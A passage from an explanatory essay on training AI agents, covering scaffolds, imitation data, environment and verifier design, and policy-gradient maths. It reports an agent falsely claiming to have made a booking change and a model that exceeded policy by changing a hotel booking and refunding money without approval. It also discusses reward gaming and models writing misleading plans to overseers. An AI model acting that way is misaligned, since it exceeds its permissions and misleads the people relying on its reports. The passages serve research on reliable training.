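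Later studies compare scaffolds around models that have already had much more training, and their results vary widely. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared two commercial coding scaffolds with METR's own simpler ones. It measured time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that an agent completes at a given success rate. Claude Opus 4.5 did better in Anthropic's Claude Code than in a ReAct loop in 50.7% of resampled versions of the data, about what chance would produce. GPT-5 did better in OpenAI's Codex than in METR's Triframe scaffold in only 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant. The test may underestimate both commercial scaffolds, because people mostly use them interactively and check the work as it goes, which METR's tasks don't allow.

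Dan and colleagues ran three open-weight models in three scaffolds. The gap between a model's scores in its best and worst scaffolds was 0.9 points for GLM-5.3, 1.7 for Kimi K3, and 7.5 for Inkling. Differences between tasks explained 32% of the variation in success, compared with 2.7% for models and 0.3% for scaffolds. The models solved 84% to 98% of the tasks, so changing the model or scaffold could not raise the success rate much. The scaffold had a clearer effect on token use. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in Pi, a scaffold with separate file tools, and 2.6 million in mini-swe-agent.

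The scaffold has much larger effects on GAIA, a benchmark of questions that an assistant has to answer with tools. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) compared a ReAct loop with two designs that separate planning from acting, across five models. Changing only the scaffold moved the accuracy of Claude Opus 4.7 on the harder questions by up to 28 percentage points. Among Anthropic's models, the strongest gained the most from a structured scaffold on the harder questions, contrary to the researchers' prediction that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold.

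On software tasks, the differences between scaffolds have tended to shrink. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, collects scores for Claude 3.5 Sonnet that range from 33.6% to 53.6% depending on the scaffold. For Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 the range is 73.2% to 77.6%, and mini-swe-agent comes within a point of the top. In one fixed scaffold, replacing Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Opus 4 raised the score from 49.0% to 73.2%. But *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports a larger gap for Opus 4.5 on the original SWE-Bench Pro, where it scored 45.9% in a standard scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code.

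The choice of benchmark probably explains part of the disagreement. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured how similarly models rank under different scaffolds. Agreement was 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard and 0.15 on OnlineMind2Web, although the second estimate is very uncertain. A plain loop with a command line is now often close to the best scaffold for programming, but this may not be true for web browsing or research.

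### Agency in the scaffold or in the weights

A designer can write the planning into the scaffold's code or leave it to the model. Triframe writes it into the code. Before every action, one call to the model suggests a strategy, several more propose actions, and others rate the proposals. A ReAct loop leaves all of this to the model. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) describes the extreme cases. When the scaffold performs every critical step and the model only fills in templates, average scores are high and similar across models. Scores differ widely between models when the model has to do everything, including recovering from faults and submitting the results.

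In 2023 this choice seemed important for safety. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had helped start the group that became METR, argued for putting agency in the scaffold. Such an agent consists of model calls that exchange ordinary text and each perform a task a person can understand. It pursues its goal through steps that people would individually judge sensible, so developers don't have to reward a measurable outcome that the agent might learn to game. Better scaffolds would also let developers get the same usefulness from weaker models. Christiano added that neglecting scaffolds would build up an overhang, meaning ability that a small later investment could release.

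Other writers developed the argument that year by asking where an agent's goal-directedness comes from. The model might be imitating an agent in its training text, training might have selected for goal-directedness because it earns high scores, or the scaffold might supply it. If the scaffold supplies it, people can read the plans and edit the goal, because both are text. If training selected for it, the goal is somewhere in the weights, and writing misleading plans could help the model achieve it. They therefore recommended fine-tuning for local qualities such as truthfulness and avoiding heavy selection for success at whole tasks.

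Critics predicted that companies would go further and train models end to end in complicated, game-like environments, producing agents that are hard to audit. They noted that AutoGPT's readable division of labour had not made it work. Christiano guessed that end-to-end training would make at most a marginal difference to performance. Another objection to scaffolds was what the computer scientist Richard Sutton calls the bitter lesson, that general methods that use more computing power have repeatedly overtaken AI systems with human knowledge built in. Supporters of scaffolds answered that developers could use that power to search among readable scaffolds.

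Practice has mostly gone the way the critics predicted. Codex is a simple loop, and METR found no advantage in using it or Claude Code over METR's own general-purpose scaffolds. Developers now put much of their effort into training the model on whole tasks. The division of work has also moved partly from the scaffold into the model. *Kimi K2.5* (2026), a report from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, describes an agent that decides for itself how to split a complex task into parts and run them in parallel. The GAIA results show that structure in the scaffold can still improve performance. Agents also remain partly legible, because they still reason in words and act through tool calls that anyone can log. However, training now rewards results, so a sensible-looking plan is weaker evidence about an agent's aims than it would have been in the agents Christiano described.

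### The imitation stage

Developers need the imitation stage partly because an agent that breaks the tool format earns no reward, however good its idea for the repair was. If g is the goal, oₜ the observation at step t and aₜ the action, the model sees the context

cₜ = (g, o₀, a₀, o₁, a₁, …, oₜ)

and training minimises, for each recorded attempt,

L = − Σₜ log p(aₜ | cₜ)

Supervised fine-tuning on recorded attempts uses next-token prediction, but only on the tokens that the agent wrote. The observations stay in the context but are left out of the loss, because the environment will supply them. A few thousand attempts can be enough to teach a format. In *KnowGPO* (2026), a search agent with 8 billion parameters was trained on about 8,100 attempts from a mixture of human demonstrations and model-assisted annotation. Afterwards, more than 98.5% of its tool calls had the correct format.

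Human demonstrations are expensive because one attempt can contain dozens of actions, all of which have to be right. In some simulated settings, a script can replace the person. ALFWorld, a text game set in a household, comes with hand-coded plans for its tasks. *Masked Diffusion Language Models are Strong and Steerable Text-Based World Models* (2026) describes replaying these plans in the game and keeping only the attempts that won, which gave about 1,000 demonstrations averaging 17 actions each.

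More often, developers copy a stronger model, called the teacher. In the talk *Modern Post-Training*, Brown (2026), applied research lead at the company Prime Intellect, recommends treating the teacher as another source of attempts. Developers can then use the same tasks and scaffold to produce imitation data, test a model or run reinforcement learning. The simplest method is to run the teacher on the tasks, discard its failed attempts and fine-tune the student on the rest. The student still learns useless steps and lucky guesses, because the filter checks only the result.

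A collection of clean successes also contains few examples of recovery from mistakes, the weakness Ross and Bagnell found in the racing game. One remedy is to let the student act and have the teacher correct it. In *Better than Your Teacher* (2024), a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters played ALFWorld while GPT-4o, which knew where the objects were, rewrote its reasoning and actions. GPT-4o was not allowed to reveal what it knew. If a phone was in a desk, it could suggest searching desks before drawers because phones are common there. The student could use that advice in another house. *Motif 3* (2026) applies a related idea to a much larger mixture of data. The developers use a preliminary model to identify decisions that tend to go wrong in failed attempts, then generate similar situations with corrected actions. They train the final model from the pretrained checkpoint on these corrections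 and complete attempts.

A model can also imitate its own successes, as Micheli and Fleuret showed in 2021. They fine-tuned GPT-2, with 345 million parameters, on 42 ALFWorld demonstrations, about 1.2% of those available. They then repeatedly had the model attempt a batch of new tasks and fine-tuned it on the attempts that succeeded. The experiment ran on a single consumer graphics card.

| Agent | Success in rooms seen in training | Success in new rooms |
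|---|---|---|
| BUTLER, the best earlier system | 40% | 37% |
| GPT-2 with 42 demonstrations | 47% | 40% |
| The same model after training on its own successes | 69% | 60% |
| GPT-2 with all 3,553 demonstrations | 91% | 95% |

The 51-point improvement over earlier systems came from the model trained on all 3,553 demonstrations, although the paper's abstract mentions it in the same sentence as the 1.2% of demonstrations. The model trained on that 1.2%, or 42 demonstrations, beat BUTLER by 29 points in familiar rooms and 23 in new ones, which is still a strong result for so little data. Its success also partly carried over to goals that people had phrased in their own words, where its success rate in new rooms rose from 22% to 37%. Micheli and Fleuret explain that they needed the demonstrations to give the model a success rate above zero before it learned from its own attempts. When they tried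 CALM, Yao's model for text games, in ALFWorld without such preparation, it could not produce any valid actions.

### Imitation at scale, and its side effects

Large developers generate most of this data artificially. *Kimi K2* (2025), Moonshot's report on its one-trillion-parameter model, explains that multi-step tool use is rare in natural text. Moonshot therefore built a pipeline, summarised in the reading notes *Read on Kimi-K2* (2025), that generates descriptions of tools, then agents and tasks that call for those tools, and finally simulated attempts at the tasks. For a calendar tool, it might produce a request to move a meeting and an attempt in which the agent looks up the meeting, finds a free hour and changes the entry. A simulator supplies most tool results quickly and cheaply, while real sandboxes execute code where correctness matters. After fine-tuning on this data, K2 went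 through reinforcement learning in real and synthetic environments.

The research notes *Kimi K3* describe a longer training sequence for Moonshot's later model. After the imitation stage, Moonshot uses reinforcement learning to train nine separate experts, specialised by subject area and by how much effort they spend. It then trains a single model to match all of them. Brown finds this generally more reliable than training one model on every ability at once.

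Developers can also introduce agent data earlier, in mid-training, as ROME's developers did with successful attempts and corrected failures. The model then learns by ordinary next-token prediction on both observations and actions, so it also practises predicting what a command will return. The imitation stage that follows can be smaller and more selective.

A developer can skip imitation if the model already succeeds often enough in the intended scaffold. *Agent Lightning v1.0* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) did this with three agents, for search, general computer tasks and programming. Reinforcement learning alone raised the search agent's score from 25.1% to 41.7% and the general agent's from 51.9% to 70.2%. But the agents started from released models, whose developers had already done the imitation during post-training. With a base model, a new tool format or a task that the model never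 completes, demonstrations are usually the easier way to get a first success.

Imitation can also do harm. Bansal and colleagues measured lower scores on unrelated benchmarks, and imitation can also teach habits that are too narrow. *Kimi K2.5* reports that adding human-designed attempts at visual tasks to this stage hurt generalisation, and that imitation on text alone worked better, even for a model that would later use images. Nvidia's *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) reports that when every token counts equally, long answers dominate the loss and the model gets worse at giving short replies to long documents. Nvidia corrected this with another round of fine-tuning that weighted conversations equally. Habits from earlier fine-tuning can also persist into reinforcement learning. In the 2026 ALFWorld experiments, small models kept exploring rooms without finishing the job until the researchers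 rewarded partial progress.

### Training in the scaffold that users will run

Reinforcement learning software used to contain its own simple agent loop, so a model could be trained in one scaffold and deployed in another with different tools, prompts and ways of summarising old steps. Rewriting a product such as Claude Code inside the training software would be a large job. *Agent Lightning* (2025), from Microsoft Research, avoids this by separating the program that runs the agent from the program that trains the model. The scaffold needs almost no changes because it sends its requests to an address that looks like an ordinary model service. Behind that address, the training software passes each request to the model being trained and records the prompt and the reply.

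This changes what the training software can observe. In the terms of a partially observable Markov decision process, the hidden state now has two parts,

sₜ = (state of the scaffold, state of the environment)

and the software sees only a list of prompts and replies, (p₁, a₁), (p₂, a₂) and so on. If each prompt simply extended the one before, it could join them into one long text. He and colleagues found that this often fails. When the scaffold summarises old steps or starts a subagent, the next prompt has a different beginning. There is a subtler cause as well. The model may write the word "having" as the tokens "h" and "aving", but when the scaffold sends the text back, the software may divide it into "hav" and "ing". The text is identical, but the model would now be training on tokens it did not choose. The version 1.0 software therefore joins two calls only if their tokens match exactly.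 In the programming runs, only 36% of attempts stayed in one piece, and the average attempt became 2.4 training samples.

Splitting attempts into pieces can distort the reward. Suppose GRPO compares two attempts at the leap-year bug, a success in three pieces and a failure in one. The average reward is 1/2 if the software counts attempts and 3/4 if it counts pieces. Counting attempts puts each result 0.5 from the average, but counting pieces puts the success only 0.25 above it and the failure 0.75 below, merely because of how the scaffold managed its text. He et al. argue for counting attempts. In their test, this change alone lowered the best score from 35.0% to 33.1%. When they also gave each attempt equal weight in the update, regardless of how many pieces it had, the score rose to 38.2%. The validation set had about 400 tasks, so chance could account for part of these differences.

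The main programming result comes from training Qwen3.5-9B in mini-swe-agent on about 6,000 repair tasks. This raised its score on SWE-bench Verified, an older benchmark of real software repairs, from 41.8% to 56.4%. The scaffold stayed the same, so the 14.6-point gain came from the change in weights. But because all the training took place in that one scaffold, it is unclear how much of the gain reflects greater skill at fixing bugs and how much reflects greater skill at using mini-swe-agent.

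Several observations suggest that models become fitted to particular scaffolds. In METR's preliminary measurements, Opus 4.5 did better with ReAct and GPT-5 with Triframe. GPT-5 in Codex often ended a fully automated test by offering further help, though there was no user, and METR suspects it was reacting to the missing dialogue. On GAIA, the multi-agent scaffold beat ReAct on the harder questions for Anthropic's models but not for Google's or OpenAI's. None of these comparisons varied the training scaffold while holding the model fixed, so other differences in training could also explain the results.

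Developers can vary the scaffold during training to try to keep the model from fitting too closely to one. Nvidia widened the range of scaffolds in the imitation data for Nemotron 3 Super, then applied reinforcement learning across 21 environments. Prime Intellect's software keeps the tasks, the scaffold and the machine that runs them as separate components, so a developer can give the same bug to a model in Codex, Claude Code or mini-swe-agent. A company that sells only one product may reasonably accept some fitting to that product's scaffold, since its users will always run the model there. A company that releases the model for others to build on should leave at least one scaffold out of training and test the finished model in it.

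## Making the tasks, environments and rewards

Besides a base model and a scaffold, a developer needs tasks for the model to attempt, often thousands of them. Each task takes place in an environment, which must define the starting state, the actions the agent may take, what it sees after each action, how the environment resets, and the time limit for each attempt. The environment also needs a verifier, a program that scores each attempt. A mistake in any of these can spoil the training. For example, if the reset is incomplete, the second attempt at the leap-year bug may begin in a repository that the first attempt has already repaired.

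OpenEnv is open-source software that gives environments a common interface. A training program calls `reset()` to start an attempt, `step()` to submit an action and `state()` to inspect the environment, as the Agentic AI Foundation's *Training agents for real-world tasks with OpenEnv* (2026) explains. Each step returns an observation, a reward and a signal that shows whether the attempt is over. The same calls can run an office calendar or a game of Wordle, in which the agent has six guesses at a hidden word. Developers no longer have to rewrite their training software for each new environment, but they still have to decide what the agent can see and what counts as success.

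### A calendar task in full

ThinkingBox, a sandbox from Microsoft for training and testing agents on business tasks, has a compact way of writing such a specification. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, define each task as

x = (b₀, g, T, U, C)

where b₀ is the starting state of the records, g the user's goal, T the set of tools, U a simulated user and C a set of hidden checks. The sandbox supplies the reset and the limit on length. The invented task below follows this pattern. A manager asks the agent to move Thursday's budget review to the first hour next week when the manager and Ana are both free.

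| Part | In this task |
|---|---|
| Starting state | A saved database with both calendars. The clock reads 9:00 on Wednesday 4 March 2026. Two of Thursday's meetings have "budget" in the title |
| Allowed actions | List events, look up busy hours, move, create or delete an event, message the manager, finish |
| What the agent sees | The request, the tool descriptions and the result of each call. Ana's calendar shows only busy hours |
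| Simulated user | A second language model, which explains, if asked, that the review is the meeting with Ana |
| Reset | A fresh copy of the database and clock for every attempt |
| Limit | 25 actions or ten minutes |
| Verifier | A comparison of the final calendars with the correct ones |

In words, the reward code does the following:

1. If the calendar server failed during the attempt, return no reward and drop the attempt from the group.
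2. Copy the starting database and, in the copy, move the review with Ana to 11:00 on Tuesday 10 March, the first hour when both are free.
3. Compare every event in the agent's final database with this copy, including title, participants, start and end, but ignore the time of the last edit.
4. Return 1 if everything matches and 0 otherwise.

Li and colleagues write this kind of all-or-nothing reward as a product of checks, each of which is 0 or 1:

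V = c₁ × c₂ × … × cₘ

Here c₁ could test whether the right meeting moved, c₂ whether its participants stayed the same and c₃ whether every other event is unchanged. The agent can look things up in any order, because the checks cover only the result. The designer still has to decide how to treat some cases. For example, an agent might delete the review and create a new one that looks the same in the calendar, but this may send everyone a cancellation notice. It would pass unless step 3 also compares the event's internal number.

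OpenEnv's maintainers report a case where omitting step 1 did harm. Sergio Paniego was training a model to paint watercolours with code and found that the reward was zero whenever the rendering program timed out or the scorer was unavailable. When a training method compares attempts in a group, a false zero teaches the model to avoid what may have been a good painting. Paniego changed the code to return no value for those attempts and left them out. Hugging Face's *ThinkingBox* documentation also describes separating infrastructure failures from failed tasks.

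Before training, the designer should run the verifier on a few attempts with known outcomes. It must pass a correct solution and fail attempts that do nothing, move the wrong budget meeting, or move the right one but delete another.

The wording of the request can matter as much as the checks. The data company Turing built Calendar Gym, an environment where agents have a limited view of other people's calendars. According to the OpenEnv maintainers, agents succeeded about 90% of the time when tasks named the calendars by explicit identifiers, and about 40% when the same tasks described them in ordinary language. People rarely refer to a calendar by its identifier, so training only on tasks that do would leave out much of what makes the work difficult.

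### Kinds of reward

| Reward | Example | In its favour | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact answer | Compare a number with the known result | Cheap and hard to dispute | Lucky guesses pass, and few real tasks have a single answer |
| Unit tests | Run the leap-year tests | Any working repair can pass | Faults outside the tests go unnoticed |
| Final state | Compare the calendars | Catches unwanted changes as well as missing ones | Someone has to know the correct result |
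| Rubric scored by a model | Answer ten written questions about a report | Covers open-ended work | The judging model makes mistakes |
| Learned preference model | Predict which of two replies people would choose | Captures qualities that people can recognise but not define | Unreliable on outputs unlike those it learned from |
| Intermediate steps | Give credit for reproducing the bug | Provides a signal before the first complete success | Can reward steps that don't help |

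Programming was the natural place to start because most software projects already have unit tests. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes how DeepSeek looked for the model's training tasks among millions of reported problems and their repairs on the code-hosting site GitHub, then used an agent to install the software and run its tests. DeepSeek kept a task only if the original human repair made at least one failing test pass and caused no passing test to fail. This check shows that the task has a solution, but the tests may still accept bad solutions or reject good ones, for instance by checking for a function name that the request never mentions. 硅星人's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), an article about China's AI data companies, reports that OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that people had validated by hand, and that an audit found substantial problems in 59.4% of the 138 tasks examined.

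How accurate a verifier has to be depends on how hard the task is. Suppose that the model truly succeeds in a share p of its attempts, and that the verifier wrongly passes a share f of the failures. Among the attempts that earn a reward, the share that don't deserve it is

f(1 − p) / (p + f(1 − p))

If a verifier wrongly accepts 2% of failed attempts (f = 2%), about 2% of rewards go to failed attempts when the model succeeds half the time. When the model succeeds only 2% of the time, almost half do. A verifier that works well for easy tasks can therefore be much too lenient for hard ones.

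A learned preference model, the kind that RLHF uses, avoids the need to define success. Its training usually assumes that

P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(a) − r(b))))

where r is the score the model learns. Only differences between scores affect this probability, so a score of 3 means nothing by itself. That is good enough for choosing the politer of two replies, but it can't establish whether the budget review moved to Tuesday.

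Rewards for intermediate steps help most when complete successes are rare, but they must be designed so that the agent can't collect them without making progress. For example, if the agent receives 0.1 each time another test passes, it can collect that reward repeatedly by breaking and repairing the same function. Subtracting 0.1 whenever a passing test starts to fail removes the gain from doing this, because the rewards over the whole attempt then add up to the final progress minus the starting progress.

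### What final-state rewards taught an agent

Checking the final state is especially useful for office work, where an agent can convincingly report work it did not do. *ThinkingBox* (Kundu and Milletari, 2026) describes an agent that told a traveller it had added a request for a quiet room when that field in the booking was still empty. In another task, a traveller wanted to change a $1,450 hotel booking from a suite to a deluxe room, which required a manager's approval under company policy. In 15 of 20 attempts, the open-weight model Qwen3.8-27B changed the room without approval, refunded money and marked the request as solved. A judge that read only the conversation might well have counted these attempts as successes.

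Microsoft then used the same checks as the reward. After 50 steps of reinforcement learning on tasks outside the benchmark, the model left this booking and its payments untouched in all 20 attempts. Its average success rate across the 507 benchmark tasks rose from 51.7% to 60.8%. According to Kundu and Milletari, the number of tasks it completed in all 20 attempts rose from 38 to 107. Li and colleagues give 10.9% for the model before this training, or about 55 tasks, so the gain may be somewhat smaller, though it is still large for a training set of only 187 tasks. But the training and test tasks shared a sandbox and the same checking system, so these results don't show how well the model would do in a real company's software.

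The reward also misses some errors in what the agent tells the user. For 477 of the 507 tasks, passing depends only on the records, so an agent that makes the correct change but describes it wrongly still passes. Li and colleagues accepted this to keep a judging model's errors from affecting the result. In the other 30 tasks, success depends partly on what the agent tells the user, such as keeping confidential hotel information secret, so they added a model-scored question about the final reply. Because each task has a single correct final state, they also excluded requests with several defensible outcomes, though many real requests are like this.

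### Scoring work that has no right answer

In the talk *Reinforcement Learning without Verifiable Rewards*, Brown (2026) suggests first trying to make the task checkable by working backwards from the solution. A model can read a document and write a question about it, and other models can confirm that the document answers the question. The agent then receives only the question and has to find the document. Similarly, the developer can remove part of a finished code change and ask the agent to restore it. If an agent uses a website that the developer can't reset, Brown recommends building a simulated version and planting the answer in it.

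DeepSeek used agents to make many of its search tasks. One agent explored an obscure subject on the web and wrote a question with a reference answer, and several others tried to answer the question. Another agent checked all the answers, and DeepSeek kept the question only if the reference answer was right and every attempted answer was wrong.

For reports and other open-ended work, developers usually need a model to judge the attempts. Brown points out that mistakes are easier to spot in hindsight, when the judge can see what each action led to. Developers can have several models study finished attempts at length, collect the faults they find and turn them into a rubric of written questions, such as whether each figure in a report has a source. A cheaper judge can then apply the rubric to thousands of attempts. *QUEST* (2026) describes research agents trained on synthetic tasks derived from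 rubrics arranged as trees, which presumably lets a broad question about quality branch into narrower ones.

Someone still has to calibrate the judge by comparing its verdicts with people's and correcting the rubric or the judge where they differ. Li and colleagues did this for a related problem, checking whether ThinkingBox's simulated users invented facts. Two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, labelled 19,390 messages and debated their disagreements. Two people then reviewed 60 messages the models had flagged and 60 they had cleared, without seeing the labels. Both reviewers agreed with all 60 clearances, but one confirmed only 32 of the 60 flags and the other only 30.

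A single accuracy figure would have hidden this pattern. The models independently agreed on about nine out of ten of all their flags, so they must have shared many of the mistakes. Asking more models to vote, which Brown also recommends, would not necessarily remove these errors. If a developer used the flags as penalties, about half the penalties would fall on acceptable messages. Rewording the rubric is often the remedy. In an earlier round with 40 messages, the reviewers found that the instructions needed to distinguish more clearly between an invented fact that could change the outcome and a harmless elaboration.

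Calibration must continue after training starts, because the trained model produces outputs that the judge has never seen. Brown therefore recommends doing a short training run in each new environment and then checking how the agent's behaviour has changed. In OpenEnv's Pelican SVG environment, the model has to write code that draws a pelican and a bicycle. Structural checks rewarded bicycle-like shapes even though the model had not learned to draw the bird, so the reward curve alone did not show whether it had learned the task. Adding a judge that looked at the picture did not solve the problem, because its feedback gave that model too little useful signal. This could happen if nearly every drawing received the same low score, since GRPO learns from differences between the scores of several attempts.

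### Producing tasks in bulk

Few developers publish the size of their training sets. DeepSeek-V3.2's agent training used about 85,000 tasks:

| Type of task | Tasks | Environment | Source of the prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 50,275 | Real web search | Written by models |
| Software repair | 24,667 | Real code and tools | Existing material |
| Problems solved by running code | 5,908 | Real code notebook | Existing material |
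| General tool use | 4,417 | 1,827 synthetic environments | Written by models |

An agent built the environments in the last row. Given a category such as travel planning, it collected data from the web, stored it in a database and wrote tools for looking it up. It then wrote a simple task, a program that solves the task using only those tools, and a second that verifies the solution. It corrected the programs until the solution passed, and then made the task harder, adding tools when necessary.

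One generated task is to plan a three-day trip from Hangzhou without repeating any city, hotel, restaurant or attraction. If the second night's hotel costs 800 yuan or more, that day's restaurants must cost less than 350 yuan in total. Finding a plan that satisfies all the rules takes a long search, but a few lines of code can check it. On a sample of 50 such tasks, the DeepSeek model used to generate them succeeded 12% of the time and GPT-5 succeeded 62% of the time.

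DeepSeek also tested whether training on synthetic tasks improves performance on other tasks. Reinforcement learning on the synthetic general tasks alone improved a fine-tuned version of the model on three tool-use benchmarks whose environments were not used in training. Training only on the far more numerous search and code tasks did not improve these scores. The variety of environments therefore seems to matter more for general tool use than the number of tasks.

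Later work has automated more of this process. In *Endless Terminals*, Gandhi, Garg and colleagues (2026) generated 3,255 command-line tasks without human annotation and removed those that looked unsolvable. *IQuest-Q1* (2026) describes a pipeline that works through a standard list of occupations so that its tasks cover many kinds of job. *ProgAgent* (2026) introduces 215 tasks in 23 domains, each with four sizes of database, so a task can become harder while its tools stay the same. In *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), DeepSeek reports turning its employees' difficult coding sessions and complaints about failures into training tasks. It also audits a task again whenever a new training run uses it, because new attempts may reveal faults that earlier ones did not.

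Environment counts are hard to compare between companies because environments vary in size. DeepSeek's synthetic environments hold two or three tasks each, while a copy of a spreadsheet program can support hundreds. The 21 environments Nvidia used for Nemotron 3 Super are probably much broader than DeepSeek's 1,827.

A generated task can also be easier than it looks. *Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?* (2026) measures the depth of command-line tasks, roughly the number of turns they require. Of 35 existing tasks, 26 had a depth of 1. New tasks made of several linked parts in the same environments all had a depth of at least 20. Generating them cost about $1.08 per accepted task, not counting evaluation.

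The last stage is to filter by difficulty, since tasks that the model always or never completes give GRPO no comparison. DeepSeek kept a general task only if the model solved it at least once in 100 attempts. Li and colleagues estimated each success rate from a number of trial attempts. If k of n attempts succeed, their estimate is a probability distribution,

p ~ Beta(k + ½, n − k + ½)

and they assign the task to whichever band contains most of that distribution: too hard (below 8%), hard (8–40%), medium (40–60%), easy (60–90%) or too easy. With no success in eight attempts, about three quarters of the distribution lies below 8%, so the task drops out. One success in eight is enough to make it "hard". They trained two smaller runs on hard and medium tasks only, and added easy ones for the largest.

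This kind of filter removes impossible tasks, but it keeps tasks whose checks accept wrong answers, because they look solvable and may even have a good success rate. This is another reason to read a sample of the successful attempts.

### Who builds environments, and what they cost

Barber and Denain, writing for the research organisation Epoch AI, gathered prices from 18 people at AI companies and their suppliers. Most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000, though a very complex software task could occasionally cost $20,000. A copy of a website cost around $20,000, and a high-quality copy of a product like the messaging service Slack cost about $300,000. Exclusive rights multiplied the price by four or five. 硅星人 reports that in China one record of a user's behaviour costs 1,000 to 3,000 yuan and a work task recorded in full costs about 10,000 yuan.

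The gap between $1.08 and $200 comes largely from human expertise. The cheap tasks started from existing environments, in a field where a program can check the result. A task about a company takeover needs someone who has worked on one. Lawyers who teach and grade models are paid $400 an hour, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). The data company Mercor, which recruits such experts, took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91% of it from developers of foundation models. According to 茄子's *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”* (2026), which relays a report by The Information, Mercor pays roughly two thirds of its revenue to contractors.

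Specialised start-ups compete with these data companies. *Nine-Person Halluminate Raises $30 Million* (Shao, 2026) profiles Halluminate, which builds simulated financial work and, according to its chief executive, Jerry Wu, sells to four of the five leading closed-model developers in the United States. In one of its tasks, an agent edits a contract using 160 files and 21 emails while the terms of the deal keep changing. AI companies also build environments themselves, partly to keep their training priorities secret. Software companies have an advantage in simulating their own products.

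Many researchers consider making the tasks, environments and rewards the harder part of training agents. Gandhi and colleagues call environments "the bottleneck for self-improving agents", and they trained their own agents with a standard algorithm, a simple loop and a reward of 0 or 1. Barber and Denain's interviewees said that finding experts is fairly easy, but managing them and checking their work is hard. They also said that a verifier needs many revisions before it is hard to exploit. One complained of website copies so buggy that they are useless for training. Mistakes are also expensive. The start-up Mechanize estimates that a developer spends about $2,400 on computing for each task, often more than the task itself cost.

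Developers also have to repeat this work as models improve. Some of Barber and Denain's interviewees discard a task once the model passes it about 70% of the time, and Wu estimates that Halluminate's environments have to double in complexity every six to eight months. Wu and several of the interviewees profit from that demand. Spending on environments is still small compared with spending on computing. Barber and Denain cite a report that Anthropic discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments in a year, compared with a projected $19 billion for OpenAI's research computing in 2026. Money is harder to turn into useful tasks than into computing, because more tasks help only if someone can check that they are sound.

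## Turning rewards into changes in the model

When an attempt ends, the verifier returns a single number, which the training software has to convert into small changes to billions of weights. The software can't differentiate the reward, because a verifier such as a test suite is an ordinary program that returns pass or fail. Policy-gradient methods therefore differentiate only the probabilities that the model gave to its actions.

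### Deriving the policy gradient

Let τ stand for a complete attempt, P_θ(τ) for the probability that a model with weights θ produces it, and R(τ) for its reward. Without discounting, the objective is the average reward,

J(θ) = Σ P_θ(τ) R(τ)

with the sum running over every possible attempt. The gradient, written ∇J, lists how fast J changes with each weight, so a small step in its direction raises the average reward. Only the probabilities depend on the weights, which gives

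∇J = Σ R(τ) ∇P_θ(τ)

Nobody can add up all possible attempts, but the trainer can sample some by running the model. A rule of calculus turns the sum into an average over such samples. Since ∇log P = ∇P / P, it follows that ∇P = P ∇log P, and therefore

∇J = Σ P_θ(τ) R(τ) ∇log P_θ(τ) = E[ R(τ) ∇log P_θ(τ) ]

The probability of an attempt is a product of the model's probability for each action and the environment's probability for each result. The logarithm turns this product into a sum, and the environment's terms drop out of the gradient because they don't contain θ. If cₜ is the context that the model sees before action aₜ, what remains is

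∇J = E[ R(τ) Σₜ ∇log π_θ(aₜ | cₜ) ]

This closely resembles the imitation stage, which also raises the log probabilities of recorded actions but gives every attempt the same weight. With rewards of only 0 and 1, the formula amounts to fine-tuning the model on its own successes while it keeps producing new ones. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), the report that introduced GRPO, describes supervised fine-tuning, PPO and GRPO with a single formula. The methods differ in where the attempts come from and how much weight each token gets.

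REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992, estimates the gradient from N attempts:

ĝ = (1/N) Σᵢ (Rᵢ − b) Σₜ ∇log π_θ(aᵢₜ | cᵢₜ)

Here ĝ is the estimate, Rᵢ is the reward of attempt i, and aᵢₜ and cᵢₜ are its action and context at step t. The trainer then adds ηĝ to the weights, where η is the learning rate, a small number such as the 10⁻⁶ used for *DeepSeekMath*. The baseline b is a number that must not depend on the actions the model chose.

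Subtracting b doesn't change the average, because the probabilities of all attempts always add up to 1:

E[ b ∇log P_θ(τ) ] = b Σ ∇P_θ(τ) = b ∇(1) = 0

Subtracting a baseline from the reward can greatly reduce the noise in the gradient estimates. Suppose one weight θ sets the probability p that the agent opens the right file, through p = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ)), and p is currently 0.25. The derivative of the log probability is 0.75 for the right file and −0.25 for a wrong one. If the right file earns 11 points and a wrong one 10, a single attempt gives a gradient estimate of either +8.25 or −2.5. The average over attempts is only 0.19, so the trainer would need many attempts just to find the right direction. With a baseline of 10.25, the average reward, the two estimates become +0.56 and +0.06. Their average is still 0.19, but every attempt now moves the weight in the right direction.

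The difference Rᵢ − b estimates the advantage, which is how much better an action or attempt turned out than the model's usual result from the same position. PPO and GRPO differ mainly in how they estimate the advantage.

### PPO and its learned critic

REINFORCE assumes that the attempts come from the current model. Attempts are expensive, so trainers often want to take several update steps with the same batch, but after the first step the attempts come from a slightly older model. PPO (proximal policy optimization), introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), corrects for this with a probability ratio,

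ρₜ = π_θ(aₜ | cₜ) / π_old(aₜ | cₜ)

and maximises the average of

min( ρₜAₜ, clip(ρₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Aₜ )

where Aₜ is the advantage and clip replaces a ratio outside the range with the nearest limit. Suppose that ε = 0.2 and that an action with a positive advantage had a probability of 0.10 under the old model. Once the new model gives it 0.12, the ratio has reached 1.2, and raising the probability further no longer increases the objective. If instead an update has pushed the probability of this good action down to 0.07, the minimum selects the unclipped term, so training can still correct the mistake. Clipping therefore removes the incentive for large steps without blocking the way back.

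PPO takes its baseline from a critic, a second network trained to predict the reward that the attempt will eventually earn from a given point. Writing V(cₜ) for this prediction, the surprise at each step is

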